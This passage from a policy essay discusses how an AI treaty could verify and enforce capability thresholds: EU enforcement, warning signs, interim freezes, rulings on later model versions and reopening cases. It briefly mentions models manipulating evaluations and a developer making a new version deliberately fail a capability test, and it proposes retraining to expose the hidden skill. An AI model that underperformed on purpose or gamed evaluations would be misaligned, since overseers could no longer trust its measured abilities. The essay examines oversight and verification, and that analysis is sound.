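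Lawyers are already arguing about whether the Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and some think an exemption for research covers the companies' internal tests. An AI treaty would probably face a similar argument, because an accused state can describe almost any unreleased model as research. The treaty's drafters should say whether the threshold applies before a model is released.

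Much of the EU's system works only because it applies to companies rather than states. A company has no vote on the Commission's decision and can't escape it without giving up European customers. The Commission investigates and also decides, which is tolerable because a court has authority over both it and the company. The United States and China don't accept any court with that authority over them.

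The Commission might also be unable to enforce its right to a model's weights outside the EU. If the accused state forbade its company to hand over the weights, the Commission could fine the company or shut it out of the European market, but it couldn't send inspectors into a data centre in that state. The accused state also might not regard the Commission as neutral. Both companies now under scrutiny are American, and American officials might see a penalty as a trade measure.

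Even so, in the invented case European law could lead to a test that the accused state had not agreed to. To stay in the European market, the company would have to cooperate, whatever its government thought of the accusation. The result would bind the company only in Europe, but other governments could act on what the Commission published.

### Warning signs instead of a single limit

Other proposals would make the first decision earlier. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs. Developers would slow or pause specified work if the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards were developing. The signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations. Wagman previously chaired the risk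 group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering.

Wagman was responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. She objects that such evaluators solve the problem inside a laboratory but not between rival states. She doesn't expect perfect verification and would settle for making cheating detectable and ensuring that its consequences outweigh the gains.

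Acting on early signs would leave more time for a retest. But someone would still have to decide whether growth was "rapid" or a manipulation attempt was "sophisticated", and two governments could disagree about that as easily as about a score of 58%. Each sign would need its own test setup, decision rule and judge.

Neither the impartial body in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* nor Finke's council of experts would clearly have the job of ruling on a disputed crossing. Chinese officials have not presented the World AI Cooperation Organization as a judge of such disputes either.

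### Rulings that arrive after the next model

Suppose a developer releases a new model every two weeks. The table shows how many would come out during each step of a case.

| Step | Time | New models at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation under MIRI's draft | 5 days | None or 1 |
| Running the invented retest, with all tasks side by side | Up to 8 days | None or 1 |
| Company's reply to the EU's preliminary findings | At least 21 days | 1 or 2 |
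| Emergency change to a limit under MIRI's draft | 30 days | 2 or 3 |
| Wait before asking the EU to reconsider a designation | 6 months | About 13 |

Few companies release models this often, and a new release may not be much more capable than the last one. But even a fast procedure would often end with a ruling on a version the developer had already replaced. The treaty therefore has to cover what happens before the ruling, what the ruling means for the next version and when someone can reopen the case.

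### Freezing a release until the ruling

An interim measure is an order that keeps things as they are while a case continues. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice took ten weeks to refuse one, which would be too slow for AI. The EU's rules are better suited to AI. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence shows an infringement at first sight and there is a risk of serious damage.

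In the invented treaty, the secretariat's order should depend on what the developer could later undo. Nobody can recall published weights, so the secretariat should forbid publication as soon as the accusing state hands over a passing score from a registered test. A model that could really do 45% of the pool would pass only about once in a thousand tests. If states disclose every test they run, few harmless models would be blocked.

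If the company only sells access, it can close the service at any time, so there is less reason to close it before the retest. Attackers could still do damage in the meantime, so the company should have to switch on the agreed safeguards at once. It would lose some customers but keep the service running. If the first laboratory's count confirmed the crossing, the secretariat could suspend sales until the second laboratory finished.

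An accusing state might complain just to slow down a rival's company, since 30 days is a long delay in this market. The order should therefore lapse after 30 days unless at least one laboratory has confirmed the crossing. If the verdict is "not crossed", the accusing state should compensate the company. The accused state should be able to ask a judge to lift the order within a few days. No council member should be able to veto the order, because a veto like the one in MIRI's draft would make it fail in the cases where it mattered most.

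### What a ruling means for the next version

Suppose the laboratories establish that the model crossed the threshold, but the company has already replaced it with a version it calls 2.1. If the ruling covers only the file the laboratories tested, the company can escape it by changing one weight, which also changes the file's hash. If the ruling covers every later model with the same brand name, the company can choose a new name.

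MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem, because the secretariat can pause a whole class of training runs. The invented treaty could do something similar for finished models. After one model crosses the threshold, any later general-purpose model from the same developer, and any model the developer built from the same weights, could be presumed to have crossed it too. The developer could release the new version with the agreed safeguards, or ask for a test to show that it is below the threshold.

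For that test, the developer should need the full verdict of "not crossed", which requires 289 or fewer successes out of 620. A model that can do 45% of the pool would get that verdict about 80% of the time. The requirement is a little hard on developers with harmless models, but those who don't get the verdict can still release with safeguards or wait for a larger test.

The developer would have a strong reason to make version 2.1 fail the test. The new version could really have lost hacking ability, for instance if the company removed cyber material from the training data. But if it writes better software than the old version and can no longer find flaws in any software, the laboratories should suspect that the test understates its ability. They could train both versions briefly on practice tasks and see whether the missing skill returns.

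The presumption should not work in the company's favour. A verdict of "not crossed" should cover only the version the laboratories tested, because the next version will usually be more capable. A crossing also should not automatically make the accused state responsible for models that foreigners build from its company's public weights. Those models may have crossed too, but a different state would have to answer for releasing them.

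### Reopening a case when testing improves

Scher and colleagues want their secretariat to follow progress in elicitation, because a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Suppose the laboratories in the invented case record 300 successes out of 620, and the verdict is "not established". Six months later, better software appears. The secretariat uses it to run the sealed copy on new tasks and records 350 successes, so the same model now crosses the threshold.

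Under its July rules, the European Commission can reopen a closed case if the earlier decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly. Better elicitation could count as such a change, since it increases what an attacker can do with the same model. A company that wants to leave the high-risk class can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

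The treaty could apply the same six-month interval to states that make accusations. Otherwise a government could keep trying new prompts until one succeeded by chance. The accusing state should first have to show, on practice tasks and other models, that its new method gets better results. The laboratories would then run the sealed copy on tasks that nobody had used to develop the method.

The accused state too should be able to reopen a case if it discovers after the ruling that the answers to some tasks had leaked into the model's training data. The laboratories can then repeat the test on the same sealed copy with new tasks.

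A finding from a reopened test should apply only from the day it is made. The company would have to add the safeguards, but the state should not pay a penalty for the six months in which the best available test had not shown a crossing. An exception would apply if the developer already knew the better method and hid it from the laboratories.

If the company published the weights during those six months, the owners of vulnerable networks could learn of the danger from the new finding, but the company could not recall the copies people had downloaded. States that worry about this could require a score of 44% or less before anyone publishes a model's weights, and allow a higher score for models that stay on the company's own servers.
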